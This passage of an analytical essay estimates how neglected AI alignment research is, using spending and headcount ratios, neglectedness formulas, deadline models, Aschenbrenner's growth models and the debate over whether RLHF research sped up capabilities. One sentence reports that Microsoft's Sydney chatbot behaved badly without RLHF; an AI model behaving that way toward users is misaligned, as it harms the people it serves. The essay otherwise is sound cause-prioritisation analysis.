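A much larger ratio concerns money. Harris discussed the risks of AI on Chris Williamson's podcast, Modern Wisdom, in an episode that The Singju Post (2026) dates to April 2026. Shortform's summary of the episode, *AI Expert Warns*, attributes to Stuart Russell the claim that for every $2,000 spent on making AI more powerful, only $1 goes towards making it safe. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of the Science paper. The figure is second-hand, and it comes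 without a year or a description of the spending it covers.

Recent spending provides a rough check on the size of the figure. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts expected capital expenditure on AI in the United States, mainly for data centres, to exceed $600 billion in 2026. One two-thousandth of $600 billion is $300 million.

Safety spending is harder to find, but staff numbers allow a rough estimate. If each of McAleese's 604 technical FTE costs $500,000 a year, including salary and overheads, the total is $302 million and the ratio is almost exactly 2,000:1. The close match with Russell's figure depends on the assumed cost per person, because the ratio would be about 4,000:1 at $250,000 each and about 1,000:1 at $1 million. Russell's figure is therefore plausible as a comparison between investment in AI infrastructure and the cost of employing safety researchers.

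The spending ratio is much less convincing as a comparison between capabilities research and safety research, because companies build data centres to serve paying customers as well as to develop new models. If a third of the $600 billion is for development, that leaves $200 billion, and the ratio falls to about 660:1. The equipment also lasts several years, whereas a salary pays for one year's work. Spreading the $200 billion over five years would reduce the ratio to about 130:1, although a full account would also include the yearly cost of equipment bought earlier.

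Safety researchers use some of the same equipment. If they used just 1% of it, their share of the $600 billion would be $6 billion, about 20 times the assumed cost of employing them, and the original ratio would fall below 100:1. The comparison also mixes American investment with McAleese's worldwide count.

At the other extreme, someone could count only the cost of training one model. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, and a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the whole process cost more than $100 million. At $500,000 each, the 300 alignment researchers of 2022 would have cost $150 million a year. By that measure, the world spent about as much on alignment as on one of its most advanced models. This is a poor measure of the balance of effort, because OpenAI was also paying for other research and other companies were building their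 own models.

The 2,000:1 spending ratio and the much lower headcount ratios can both be correct. If frontier researchers cost the same per person as safety researchers, the ratio of staff costs equals the ratio of headcounts, which is at most 17:1 for the counts of 10,000 and 604. Nearly all the rest of the difference comes from data centres. The $600 billion works out to $60 million for each of 10,000 frontier researchers. This makes alignment more neglected than it appears from headcounts only if alignment researchers could make good use of more equipment. Someone working on a mathematical proof may need very little, while someone studying how a frontier model behaves during training may need a great deal.

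Bengio and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, which they described as comparable to spending on capabilities. That would mean a ratio of capabilities to safety spending of no more than 2:1, and it puts a number on the "comparable resources" that Hinton, a co-author, had called for in 2023. The target applies to research budgets, so it can't be compared directly with the 2,000:1 figure, which makes sense only if it includes data centres. Companies could show how far they are from the target by publishing what they spend on safety and capabilities research, including the cost of computing for both.

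## Inferring marginal value from the size of the alignment field

Ratios of people, papers or money all compare alignment with capabilities. The usual formula for estimating what one more person would achieve contains only the alignment side. It comes from a framework that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving created for comparing causes and that 80,000 Hours later turned into a product of three terms:

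Importance = good done / share of the problem solved

Tractability = share of the problem solved / proportional increase in effort

Neglectedness = proportional increase in effort / extra person

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra person, because the other units cancel. 80,000 Hours calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". To score tractability, it asks what share of the remaining problem people would solve by doubling the effort on it.

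In *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt gives the same formula in terms of calculus. If V is the good done, p is the share of the problem solved and S is the amount of work being done, then

dV/dS = (dV/dp) × (dp / (dS/S)) × (1/S)

The 1/S term is neglectedness. When S is the number of alignment researchers, one more person increases the effort by a fraction 1/S, or 1/300 for a field of 300. This fraction doesn't depend on the number of capabilities researchers. If companies hired another 100,000 of them, Aschenbrenner's ratio would double, but neglectedness would stay at 1/300. The new researchers might still change the value of alignment work, for example by leaving less time for it, but that effect would have to come through importance or tractability.

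### Logarithmic returns

We can infer marginal value from neglectedness only if we also know how tractability changes as the field grows. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort solves the same additional share of the problem. Tractability is then the same at every field size S, and marginal value is proportional to 1/S.

| Alignment count | Increase in effort from one more person | Value of one more person, compared with a field of 300 |
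|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.33% | 100% |
| 604 | 0.17% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 30% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 10% |

Growth from 300 people to 1,000 therefore cuts the value of one more person by 70%, however the number of capabilities researchers changes. The headcount ratio can even move in the opposite direction. Between McAleese's counts for 2022 and 2025, neglectedness fell by half, but the ratio would have risen slightly if machine learning as a whole had grown by 35% a year. Anyone relying on the ratio would then have valued a newcomer slightly more than before, while the formula gives about half as much.

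Cotton-Barratt derives logarithmic returns by treating a research field as a collection of separate problems. He assumes that their difficulty varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are about as valuable as easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the others. Suppose ten problems take one year of work each, another ten take ten years each, and another ten take 100 years each. Researchers who start with the easiest will spend 10 years on the first ten problems, 100 on the next ten and 1,000 on the last ten. Each set of ten does about as much good as the one before but takes ten times as much work.

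Researchers rarely know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field that works on all its problems at once. He used 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. After 1,000 units of effort, extra work was worth about a quarter as much as after 200 units, compared with a fifth under exactly logarithmic returns. The logarithmic approximation was less accurate between 1,000 and 2,000 units, where the value of extra work fell by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.

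In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) reports that data on drug approvals, quality of life and past research progress support the pattern. But he warns that it can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and alignment may well be near its beginning.

Returns could also diminish more slowly. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, assumed in 2021 that the marginal value of spending by GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, was proportional to 1/S^0.375. If alignment followed that curve, growth from 300 people to 1,000 would cut the value of one more person by 36%, about half the fall under logarithmic returns. If returns didn't diminish at all, tractability would rise exactly as fast as neglectedness fell, and the field's size wouldn't affect the value of one more person. The three-term formula is true in all these cases because its terms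 always cancel, so it can't show which curve describes alignment.

Cotton-Barratt's argument concerns all the effort a field has ever received, while 80,000 Hours counts current staff or annual spending. If alignment had grown steadily by 21% a year to reach 604 people, it would have received about 3,500 person-years of work, and one more person-year would add 0.03%. The difference between the two measures hardly affects comparisons of alignment with its own past, because total effort grows at the same rate as staff in a steadily growing field. It matters more in comparisons with older fields. A field that had employed 600 people for 50 years would have received 30,000 person-years, almost nine times as much as alignment, although a count of current staff would make the two look equally neglected.

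### Increasing returns in a small field

In a very small field, each newcomer may add more than the one before. A researcher working alone has to choose a problem, write the software, run the experiments and find the mistakes, while ten people can divide these jobs and build on each other's results. If a field's output grew with the square of its size, one more person would be worth about twice as much in a field of 20 as in a field of 10. A low headcount would then be a reason to work on something else, unless other people were also about to join.

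80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are possible at very small scales, but is unsure even about that, because the first people to study a problem also find out whether it is worth pursuing. It considers increasing returns more likely within a single organisation.

Alignment as a whole has probably outgrown this stage. McAleese's 604 technical FTE worked at 67 organisations, which is enough for people to specialise in subjects such as interpretability or evaluations. Some lines of research are much smaller. The Alignment Research Center had 4 FTE in his table, and a fifth person there might well add more than the fourth did.

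A different objection is that some problems yield almost no benefit until someone finishes solving them, just as a half-developed vaccine protects nobody. One critic of the framework gave alignment as a possible example, since a nearly aligned superintelligence might still be disastrous. If such a problem needs a known amount of work, the last year of work is as necessary as the first, and returns do not diminish before the problem is solved.

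But nobody knows how much work alignment needs, and this uncertainty can make expected returns logarithmic again. Suppose the total is somewhere between 1,000 and about a million person-years, a range of ten doublings, and is equally likely to fall within any of them. Judged from the start, each doubling of effort has a 10% chance of completing the work. The expected benefit therefore grows logarithmically with effort, even though the actual benefit arrives all at once. Cotton-Barratt recommends this kind of model for fields where one discovery is worth far more than the rest.

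### The shortage of mentors

The formula also treats all newcomers as interchangeable. In 2026 the alignment field has far more junior applicants than it can absorb and few people who can supervise them.

Many AI safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will still finish one in 2026, three or four times the number of technical researchers McAleese counted in 2025. Entry-level jobs are scarce. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight safety organisations were advertising in June. Only about four of these (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small and excludes frontier AI companies and jobs filled without advertising.

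More encouragingly, *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an analysis of about 600 fellows, suggests that 80% of former fellows now work in AI safety, though it presents the figure as preliminary. But unless the field grows extremely fast, many of this year's fellows will have to work elsewhere. If 80% of 2,000 fellows found jobs in the field, they would fill 1,600 positions, more than the 1,100 people McAleese counted in technical and non-technical work combined. The number of positions needed would be somewhat smaller, because some people complete several fellowships.

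Lack of money is only part of the reason junior jobs are scarce. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs a large fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before supervision suffers. Organisations with money to hire therefore look for people who need little supervision. MATS matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis of its applications.

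Teichman describes his findings as a synthesis of impressions, and MATS has an interest in concluding that fellowships are valuable to employers. But MATS trains mostly junior researchers and has little to gain from reporting that the field cannot absorb them, so that claim is more credible. The claim also helps explain why the field seemed short of both people and jobs in 2023.

A simple model shows how a shortage of mentors changes the value of a newcomer. Suppose a field of 600 consists of 100 people who can supervise others and 500 who need supervision. Suppose also that its effective effort is the geometric mean of the two numbers, so that neither group achieves much without the other. (A reply from 80,000 Hours to the critic suggested a similar formula for money and talent.) With logarithmic returns,

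share of the problem solved = k × ln √(seniors × juniors) + constant
= (k/2) × ln(seniors) + (k/2) × ln(juniors) + constant

where k measures tractability. Each group now has its own neglectedness term. One more senior increases effective effort by 1/(2 × 100), or 0.5%, while one more junior increases it by 1/(2 × 500), or 0.1%. The simple formula would give 0.17% for both. If supervision were a strict limit of five juniors per senior, one more junior would add nothing, and one more senior would make room for five.

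Junior entrants also have to consider who would take their place. If 1,000 people apply for 30 fellowships, the applicant ranked 31st is probably almost as good as the one ranked 30th, so admitting one instead of the other makes little difference. If only one in ten successful applicants adds a researcher the field would otherwise lack, an entrant to a field of 604 increases its effort by 0.017% on average, the same proportion that one additional researcher would add to a field of about 6,000.

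The discount should be smaller for some applicants. Many fellowships have left places unfilled, which suggests that too few applicants met their standards. However, *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) describes "near misses", people who would have been a good fit but whom fellowships turned away for lack of space. It does not report how common they are. Programmes may differ in this, and a strong applicant adds most at one that would otherwise leave the place empty.

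Juniors may also become mentors, so their value should not be judged only by their first job. But the organisations Teichman interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They had found that senior engineers used AI agents much more effectively, because juniors often accepted badly designed code. A junior who learns to choose good research questions and work independently has better prospects than one who mainly runs experiments for other people.

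**Senior entrants** are worth more than 1/S suggests if they can supervise alignment research. An experienced machine learning researcher might soon do this, but seniority in another profession may not transfer. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and consulting. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Research management may suit some of them better, because good research managers don't have to be outstanding researchers.

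Very fast growth could also make it harder to recognise good work. In a LessWrong discussion about government funding, one alignment researcher argued that $100 billion a year would attract so many weak projects that they would soon make up more than 90% of the field. The people running those projects would then set the field's standards and influence who got grants. Alignment has no test as good as the clinical trials that show whether a cancer treatment works. Another participant replied that creating more permanent research posts usually leads to more good research, and cited France, which has many such posts and is successful in pure mathematics. The objection is serious for a sudden, very large increase in funding, but it gives little reason not to add a few hundred well-supervised people to a field that is smaller than linguistics.

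### How many people would be enough

McAleese has suggested a rough answer based on past projects. A commenter on his 2025 post compared alignment with work on climate change, noting that the United Kingdom alone had 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023. McAleese preferred to compare alignment with fairly recent technical projects with a specific goal. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem.

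McAleese got the staff numbers from ChatGPT with web search. They need checking against historical records, because a chatbot can easily confuse a project's peak staff with everyone who ever worked on it, or mix scientists with construction workers. He also gave two extreme examples, about 400,000 people for the Apollo programme and one, Isaac Newton, for the law of universal gravitation. Because the range is so wide, the answer depends almost entirely on which projects someone considers comparable.

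Even accurate numbers would be weak evidence that a few thousand people are enough. A list of successful projects leaves out the problems that thousands of people worked on and failed to solve. Apollo's engineers could also test their rockets, while alignment researchers disagree about whether tests on current models say much about more powerful ones. And a field can make progress on a problem without solving it in time. When a reader asked Hilton whether the alignment field should grow to 500 people or 500,000, one answer was that a few thousand seemed "minimally sufficient", which makes the number a minimum rather than a target.

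Logarithmic returns don't imply a point at which the field has enough people. At 3,000 people, one more still increases the effort by 0.03%. Whether adding that person is worthwhile depends on the problem's importance and tractability, and on what the person would otherwise do.

Another commenter accepted that a few thousand people might be enough, but thought having too few would be much worse than having too many. For society as a whole, this is a strong argument. At an assumed $500,000 each, 3,000 unnecessary researchers would cost $1.5 billion a year, or 0.25% of expected American investment in AI in 2026. If a shortage of 3,000 researchers raised the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand, the expected loss would be about eight million of the eight billion people now alive. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the salaries would be the bigger concern only if it were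 far smaller.

The argument is less convincing as a case for hiring as fast as possible, because it assumes that extra people do no harm. If senior researchers are already short of time, hiring too many juniors could slow the best work. The argument also doesn't settle what any one person should do, since that person might do more good in another neglected field.

### How precise the count needs to be

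Hilton thought a more precise count would not change anyone's decisions. The scoring system in 80,000 Hours' framework makes it possible to test this. It gives a problem 8 points for neglectedness if 100 people work on it, 6 points if 1,000 do and 4 points if 10,000 do. These scores follow the formula

Neglectedness score = 12 − 2 × log₁₀(S)

so a difference of two points means a factor of ten. A field of 300 scores only a quarter of a point more than a field of 400. Even Hilton's full interval, from 200 to 1,000 people, covers just 1.4 points.

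80,000 Hours adds this score to similar ones for importance and tractability. If two problems' totals differ by at least 4 points, a factor of 100, it is reasonably confident that the higher-scoring one is better to work on. It treats differences of 3 points or less as close calls. Only an enormous error in the alignment count could reverse a 4-point lead.

An error in the headcount could easily reverse a small lead in marginal value. Philanthropists spend about $400 million a year on ending factory farming, according to 80,000 Hours. At $500,000 each, McAleese's 604 technical FTE would cost $302 million. If the two causes were equally important and tractable, an extra dollar would do about 1.3 times as much good in alignment. That lead would disappear if the alignment field had 800 people, 32% more than McAleese counted. One reader had suggested that the true number was 50 to 100% higher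 than his count, so a more precise count could change the decision between these two causes.

If alignment were ten times better on importance and tractability combined, the field would need 8,000 people, about 13 times McAleese's count, before the causes were level. More generally,

Break-even alignment count = 800 × R

where R is importance times tractability for alignment, divided by the same product for factory farming. Comparing the prevention of animal suffering with the prevention of a human catastrophe requires difficult moral judgments, and estimating tractability means predicting how research will go. R could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Hilton was right that, for most comparisons of this kind, refining the alignment count is not the best use of time.

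The break-even count also depends on uncertain spending figures. If an alignment researcher cost $250,000 a year, the count at R = 1 would be 1,600 instead of 800. The framework page of 80,000 Hours puts spending on factory farming at under $100 million, compared with $400 million in its career guide. At the original cost per researcher, the lower figure would reduce the count to under 200. The comparison is also uneven because the $400 million covers only philanthropy, while McAleese's count includes researchers whom companies pay.

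Changing the definition of the problem can cause a larger error than miscounting. Neglectedness is 14 times as large if we use the narrow count of 42 people working directly on aligning superintelligence instead of McAleese's 604. Someone who uses the narrow count must also measure importance narrowly, including only the part of the risk that this work could reduce. 80,000 Hours warns that assessing importance for one version of a problem and neglectedness for another will distort the result.

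For someone choosing a career, the size of the field may matter less than how well the work suits them. 80,000 Hours gives up to 4 points for personal fit, and the difference between a reasonable fit and an exceptional one is 2 points, a factor of ten. Moving from one end of Hilton's range for the size of the field to the other changes the score by less than that.

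## When the number of capabilities researchers affects marginal value

The 1/S formula for neglectedness leaves out capabilities researchers, but their number could matter if alignment has a deadline. Suppose people must solve alignment before anyone builds an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe. Capabilities researchers bring that deadline closer, so having more of them leaves less time for alignment research. This is the best reason for comparing the two groups instead of counting alignment researchers alone.

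### A model with a deadline

A simple model illustrates the argument. Let S be the number of alignment researchers and C the number of capabilities researchers. Dangerous AI arrives once capabilities researchers have done another A person-years of work, so the time left is

T = A / C

and the alignment work done by the deadline, in person-years, is

W = S × T = SA / C

Let F(W) be the probability that W person-years of alignment research are enough. W equals A, the person-years of capabilities research, divided by the ratio of capabilities researchers to alignment researchers, so in this model the ratio determines the chance of success. If A is a million, a ratio of 333:1 allows about 3,000 person-years of alignment research, and a ratio of 100:1 allows 10,000.

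The value of one more alignment researcher is a separate matter. That person works for the remaining A/C years, and each person-year raises the chance of success by F'(W), the slope of F. Since A/C equals W/S,

Value of one more researcher = F'(W) × A/C = (1/S) × W × F'(W)

The 1/S is neglectedness again, and W × F'(W) is tractability, the gain from a given proportional increase in alignment work. C affects marginal value only by changing W.

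A larger C shortens the time left, so a newcomer gets less done, but it also reduces the total amount of alignment work, which makes each person-year more valuable if returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, F'(W) is k/W for some constant k, so the two effects cancel and the newcomer's value is k/S whatever C is. If F' falls faster than 1/W, a larger C raises the newcomer's value. If F' falls more slowly than 1/W, or rises, a larger C lowers it.

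The table gives an example of each case, with 300 alignment researchers and A at one million. Doubling C from 100,000 to 200,000 cuts the time left from ten years to five, and W from 3,000 person-years to 1,500.

| Returns to alignment work | Chance of success when C doubles | Value of one more researcher, C = 100,000 | Value of one more researcher, C = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall faster than 1/W: F = 1 − e^(−W/1,000) | 95% to 78% | 0.05 percentage points | 0.11 points |
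| Logarithmic: 10 points per doubling of W, with F = 50% at 3,000 | 50% to 40% | 0.048 points | 0.048 points |
| Constant: F = W/10,000 | 30% to 15% | 0.10 points | 0.05 points |
| Increasing: F = (W/10,000)² | 9% to 2% | 0.06 points | 0.015 points |

Doubling C makes failure more likely in every row, but it makes an extra alignment researcher more valuable in only one. A lopsided ratio therefore suggests a lower chance of success, but it isn't by itself evidence of high marginal value. Marginal value also depends on the size of the field. A field of 30 alignment researchers facing 10,000 capabilities researchers has the same 333:1 ratio, and the same chance of success, as a field of 300 facing 100,000, but one more person is worth ten times as much in the smaller field.

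Even in the first row, the newcomer's value peaks at 300,000 capabilities researchers and then falls. With three million, only four months would be left, and one more alignment researcher would add 0.03 points, less than at 100,000. The value must eventually fall as C grows, for any F, because a probability cannot drop below zero. If every halving of W lowered the chance of success by at least ten percentage points, that chance would reach zero within ten halvings.

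The direction of the effect depends on how optimistic someone is. Suppose our uncertainty about how much work alignment needs is lognormal. Then W × F'(W) is greatest when the chance of success is exactly 50%. More capabilities researchers make an extra alignment researcher more valuable if the chance is above 50%, and less valuable if it is below. An optimist like Aschenbrenner could therefore cite a large number of capabilities researchers as a reason to join the alignment field. Someone who thinks failure is likely should draw the opposite conclusion from the same number, at least about the value of one more person.

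### How the timing of the work matters

The model assumes that the alignment field stays the same size until the deadline. If the field grows instead, C no longer cancels under logarithmic returns. Suppose the field starts with 300 researchers and grows 21% a year. It would do about 9,000 person-years of work in ten years but only about 2,500 in five. Someone who joined today and stayed until the deadline would add 0.11% to the total over ten years, or 0.20% over five. If a larger C moves the deadline from ten years away to five, this person becomes nearly twice as valuable, because fewer people have time to join later.

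This advantage disappears if the newcomer also helps the field grow. A person who trains others, who then train others, loses more from a short deadline than someone who only does research. If the newcomer's contribution grew at the same 21% a year as the field, it would be 0.33% of the total in both cases.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares futures in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. An earlier date makes each person's work on the risk of AI taking control more valuable, because fewer people will have worked on it by then, but it also gives the field less time to train people, improve its understanding and start larger projects.

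MacAskill and Taylor estimate that, if humans stay in control, the future is worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. A person who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. They find it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this condition. For donors they favour the 2035 scenario, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027. They call the note rough, and its numbers are judgments, but it supports the view that a closer deadline makes some contributions more valuable and others less.

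The deadline model also treats ten people working for one year as equal to one person working for ten. Some research can't be sped up that much by adding people. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects replies from 11 experts on whether people worried about AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. One expert describes a problem that takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study, or ten years with it, and supposes that humanity has only five years after AGI arrives before someone causes a catastrophe.

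Those five years are enough for half of the problem, so researchers need ten years before AGI to solve the other half. If extra capabilities researchers shorten the time to AGI from ten years to eight, no number of additional alignment researchers can make up the lost two years. More capabilities researchers then lower the value of another alignment researcher and raise the value of slowing capabilities down.

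The assumption that doubling C halves the time left is probably also too strong, because capabilities researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for equipment. If the rate of progress rose with the square root of C, doubling C would shorten the time left by 29% instead of 50%. C would then have a weaker effect in the other rows of the table, but the logarithmic result would not change.

### *Existential Risk and Growth*

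Before he wrote about the 300:1 ratio, Aschenbrenner had built an economic model of a similar contest between progress and safety. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, divides the economy into a consumption sector and a safety sector. The safety sector makes things that reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as better locks for nuclear weapons. Consumption increases the risk, because it brings more emissions, more hazardous biotechnology and more powerful AI. With Y for total consumption (C in the paper) and H for total safety output, the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is

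Risk = δ × Y^ε × H^(−β)

where δ is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety output lowers it. Scientists in each sector produce ideas that make the sector more productive:

New ideas per year = (number of scientists)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ

Aschenbrenner assumes that λ is at most 1 and φ is below 1. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of scientists less than doubles the flow of ideas. The split of scientists between the two sectors is the model's closest equivalent to a ratio of capabilities researchers to alignment researchers.

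Aschenbrenner first assumes that society never changes this split. Both sectors then grow at the same rate in the long run. Risk falls towards zero if ε is smaller than β, settles at a constant level if they are equal, and rises without limit if ε is larger. The ratio of consumption scientists to safety scientists, whether 99 to 1 or 1 to 1, affects how high the risk is at any given time but not which way it eventually moves.

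He then lets society choose the split, assuming that people care mostly about their own near future. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If ε is somewhat larger than β, and the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, they eventually move almost all scientists into safety. Risk rises for a long time and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

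Aschenbrenner illustrated this with ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, choosing other values so that about 95% of workers were in the consumption sector at the date representing today. This 19:1 ratio is the best choice by the standards of the impatient people in the model. Someone who cared more about later generations would want more safety work. Whether the imbalance is a mistake therefore depends on how much the distant future should count.

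If ε is too much larger than β, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, even if nearly everyone works on safety. The condition is

(ε − β) / β > αλ / (1 − φ)

where α measures how much new ideas raise output. Safety work can't improve the chance of surviving indefinitely in this case, so its marginal value for that purpose is zero. Aschenbrenner thought this case surprisingly possible. With αλ/(1 − φ) at 1/2, the low end of the range he considered realistic, an ε of 3/4 and any β below 1/2 would be enough.

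The risk equation also implies that higher economic output makes safety work more valuable in one respect. A 1% increase in safety output lowers the yearly risk by about β%, so the absolute reduction is larger when the risk is higher. With ε at 0.4, doubling consumption raises the risk by 32%, and the reduction from extra safety work also grows by 32%.

But the chance of surviving in the long run depends on all future risk. If X is the sum of every future year's risk, that chance is e^(−X). Cutting every year's risk by 1% raises that chance by about 0.01 × X × e^(−X), which is greatest when X is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. Above that point, more risk makes safety work less valuable, because a society that avoids one catastrophe will probably suffer another. The result resembles the deadline model, in which extra capabilities researchers first raise and then lower the value of an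 alignment researcher.

Critics have questioned the risk equation. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* calls it a vast simplification and concludes that the model should change people's minds only a little. The philosopher David Thorstad objects, according to a *Summary* of his paper, that the model ties risk to consumption, while new technology plausibly causes the most worrying risks. There is also little evidence on ε and β. Aschenbrenner inferred that ε was larger than β mainly because risk seemed to have risen over the past century even though society had started spending more on safety.

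A later paper with the same title answers part of Thorstad's objection by making risk depend on the level of technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), society can consume some fraction x of what its technology allows and give up the rest for safety. With Z for the level of technology (A in the paper),

Consumption = Z × x

Risk = δ × Z^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

These conditions on α and β mean that new technology raises the risk if x stays the same, but that society can use its extra wealth to lower the risk without consuming less than before. There is no separate count of safety researchers.

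Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speeding up all technology together reduces the total risk, provided that long-run survival is possible at all. Society passes through each dangerous stage faster and becomes rich enough to pay for strict safety measures sooner. In their illustration, a sudden leap of ten years in technology raises the chance of long-run survival, which is about 65%, by 0.7 percentage points. The abstract of a 2025 version adds that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high.

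This seems to contradict the deadline model, where faster capabilities progress always lowers the chance of success. The difference is that the deadline model speeds up capabilities alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of their own in which only the dangerous technology speeds up. Protective measures follow a fixed timetable, so that risk at time t is

Risk = Z × (1 + t)^(−2)

If Z grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, the total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%, but if Z grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Hiring more capabilities researchers is closer to this example than to a balanced acceleration, because hiring them does not automatically produce more alignment research.

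The optimistic result also requires that society respond to the danger more or less sensibly, and that the danger come mostly from living with a technology. If each discovery instead carries a one-time, fixed chance of disaster and policy doesn't change, the speed of discovery makes no difference to the total risk.

### Side effects on capabilities

Some people also use the ratio to argue that alignment researchers need not worry much about accidentally helping capabilities. The LessWrong commenter who called the 100,000-to-300 comparison a reason for hope thought it plausible that the alignment field had so far done more harm than good. But the commenter wrote that with 100,000 capabilities researchers already at work, one more was "a drop in the bucket".

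The deadline model gives a precise version of this argument. Suppose someone's work adds as much to alignment as *a* average alignment researchers would, and as much to capabilities as *b* average capabilities researchers would. Alignment effort rises by a fraction a/S and capabilities effort by b/C. Because W is proportional to S/C, the amount of alignment work done by the deadline goes up, for small changes, if a/S is larger than b/C. The break-even point is

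b / a = C / S

This is the headcount ratio, so it directly affects the answer here. If there are 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers, someone who does one alignment researcher's work could also do the work of up to 333 capabilities researchers before causing net harm. If there are under 10,000 frontier researchers and about 1,000 people working on alignment, the limit is at most 10.

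The limit of 333 is easy to misuse because it measures side effects in units of average machine learning researchers, most of whom do little to advance frontier AI. If researchers outside the frontier each count as 5% of a frontier researcher, the whole field is equal to only 14,500 frontier researchers. Dividing by 300 gives a limit of 48. An alignment project that produces a training method worth 50 frontier researchers would then do slightly more harm than good, even though 50 is well below 333.

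The formula also assumes that equal proportional changes matter equally. If some alignment research can't be hurried, lost time is worse than the formula implies. Suppose a 1% increase in capabilities effort does five times as much harm as a 1% increase in alignment effort does good. The limits then fall from 333 to 67 and from 10 to 2. If the work does nothing for alignment, *a* is zero, and any capabilities side effects make the work net harmful whatever the ratio.

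Two experts in *Anonymous advice* used arguments like the commenter's. One thought that a single project not meant to advance capabilities probably had very little effect compared with the many projects that were. This expert still advised against work on the main obstacles to AGI unless it clearly benefited alignment or researchers took care to limit the harm, for instance in how they published it. The other argued that companies already had such strong reasons to advance capabilities that a few more people would add little.

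The expert who worried about lost time recommended avoiding capabilities work as a rule and keeping any unavoidable advances private. This disagreement is mostly about *b* and how harmful it is to lose time, so a better count of capabilities researchers would not resolve it.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers used to align the chatbots of 2023, is the best-documented test of the argument. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as alignment research. It also helped turn language models into useful products, and critics argued that it had sped up dangerous progress. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

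He argued that researchers could make little progress on harder alignment problems until they had put basic solutions into practice. More ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, use the same technical ingredients. Building a working system also lets researchers see how it fails. But he did not think all work on RLHF helped alignment, and he wanted researchers to justify each project by the failures it addressed.

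He argued that accidental progress from safety researchers' work should be a small part of total AI progress unless the details of a case showed otherwise. His reasons were that they were a small fraction of the people in AI, were not trying to speed it up, and worked in a field where extra people brought diminishing returns.

Christiano made a "wild" guess that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. In a workforce of 10,000, 0.3% is the output of 30 average researchers, so one person's effect can be significant even in a large field.

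The work could still pass the break-even test. McAleese found an estimate of 50 full-time technical safety researchers for 2020, so the average researcher supplied 2% of the field's effort. To offset a 0.3% acceleration of capabilities, Christiano would have had to contribute only about 15% as much to alignment as the average researcher did. This supports his defence if his guess is roughly right, but he was judging his own work and excluded much of what happened after he left OpenAI.

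In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that the cost was much higher. The critic thought that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The critic attributed most of that to RLHF, because it seemed to be the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3.

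Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people had not realised how good language models had become. He thought training the model to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which appeared to have been trained for months without RLHF. It behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially unviable. Other commenters blamed its behaviour on poor training data. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because the systems differed in other ways.

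The two sides came closer once they estimated the time lost. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted this as reasonable and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because the money would go towards AGI more directly than most investment does.

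The loss can be calculated from these estimates without counting capabilities researchers. In the deadline model, the alignment work lost is the time lost multiplied by the number of alignment researchers. For a field of 300, losing one to four weeks means losing 6 to 23 person-years of work, and losing 8 to 16 weeks means losing 46 to 92. If RLHF research was responsible for the whole acceleration, it would have to produce at least that much useful alignment work to offset the loss.

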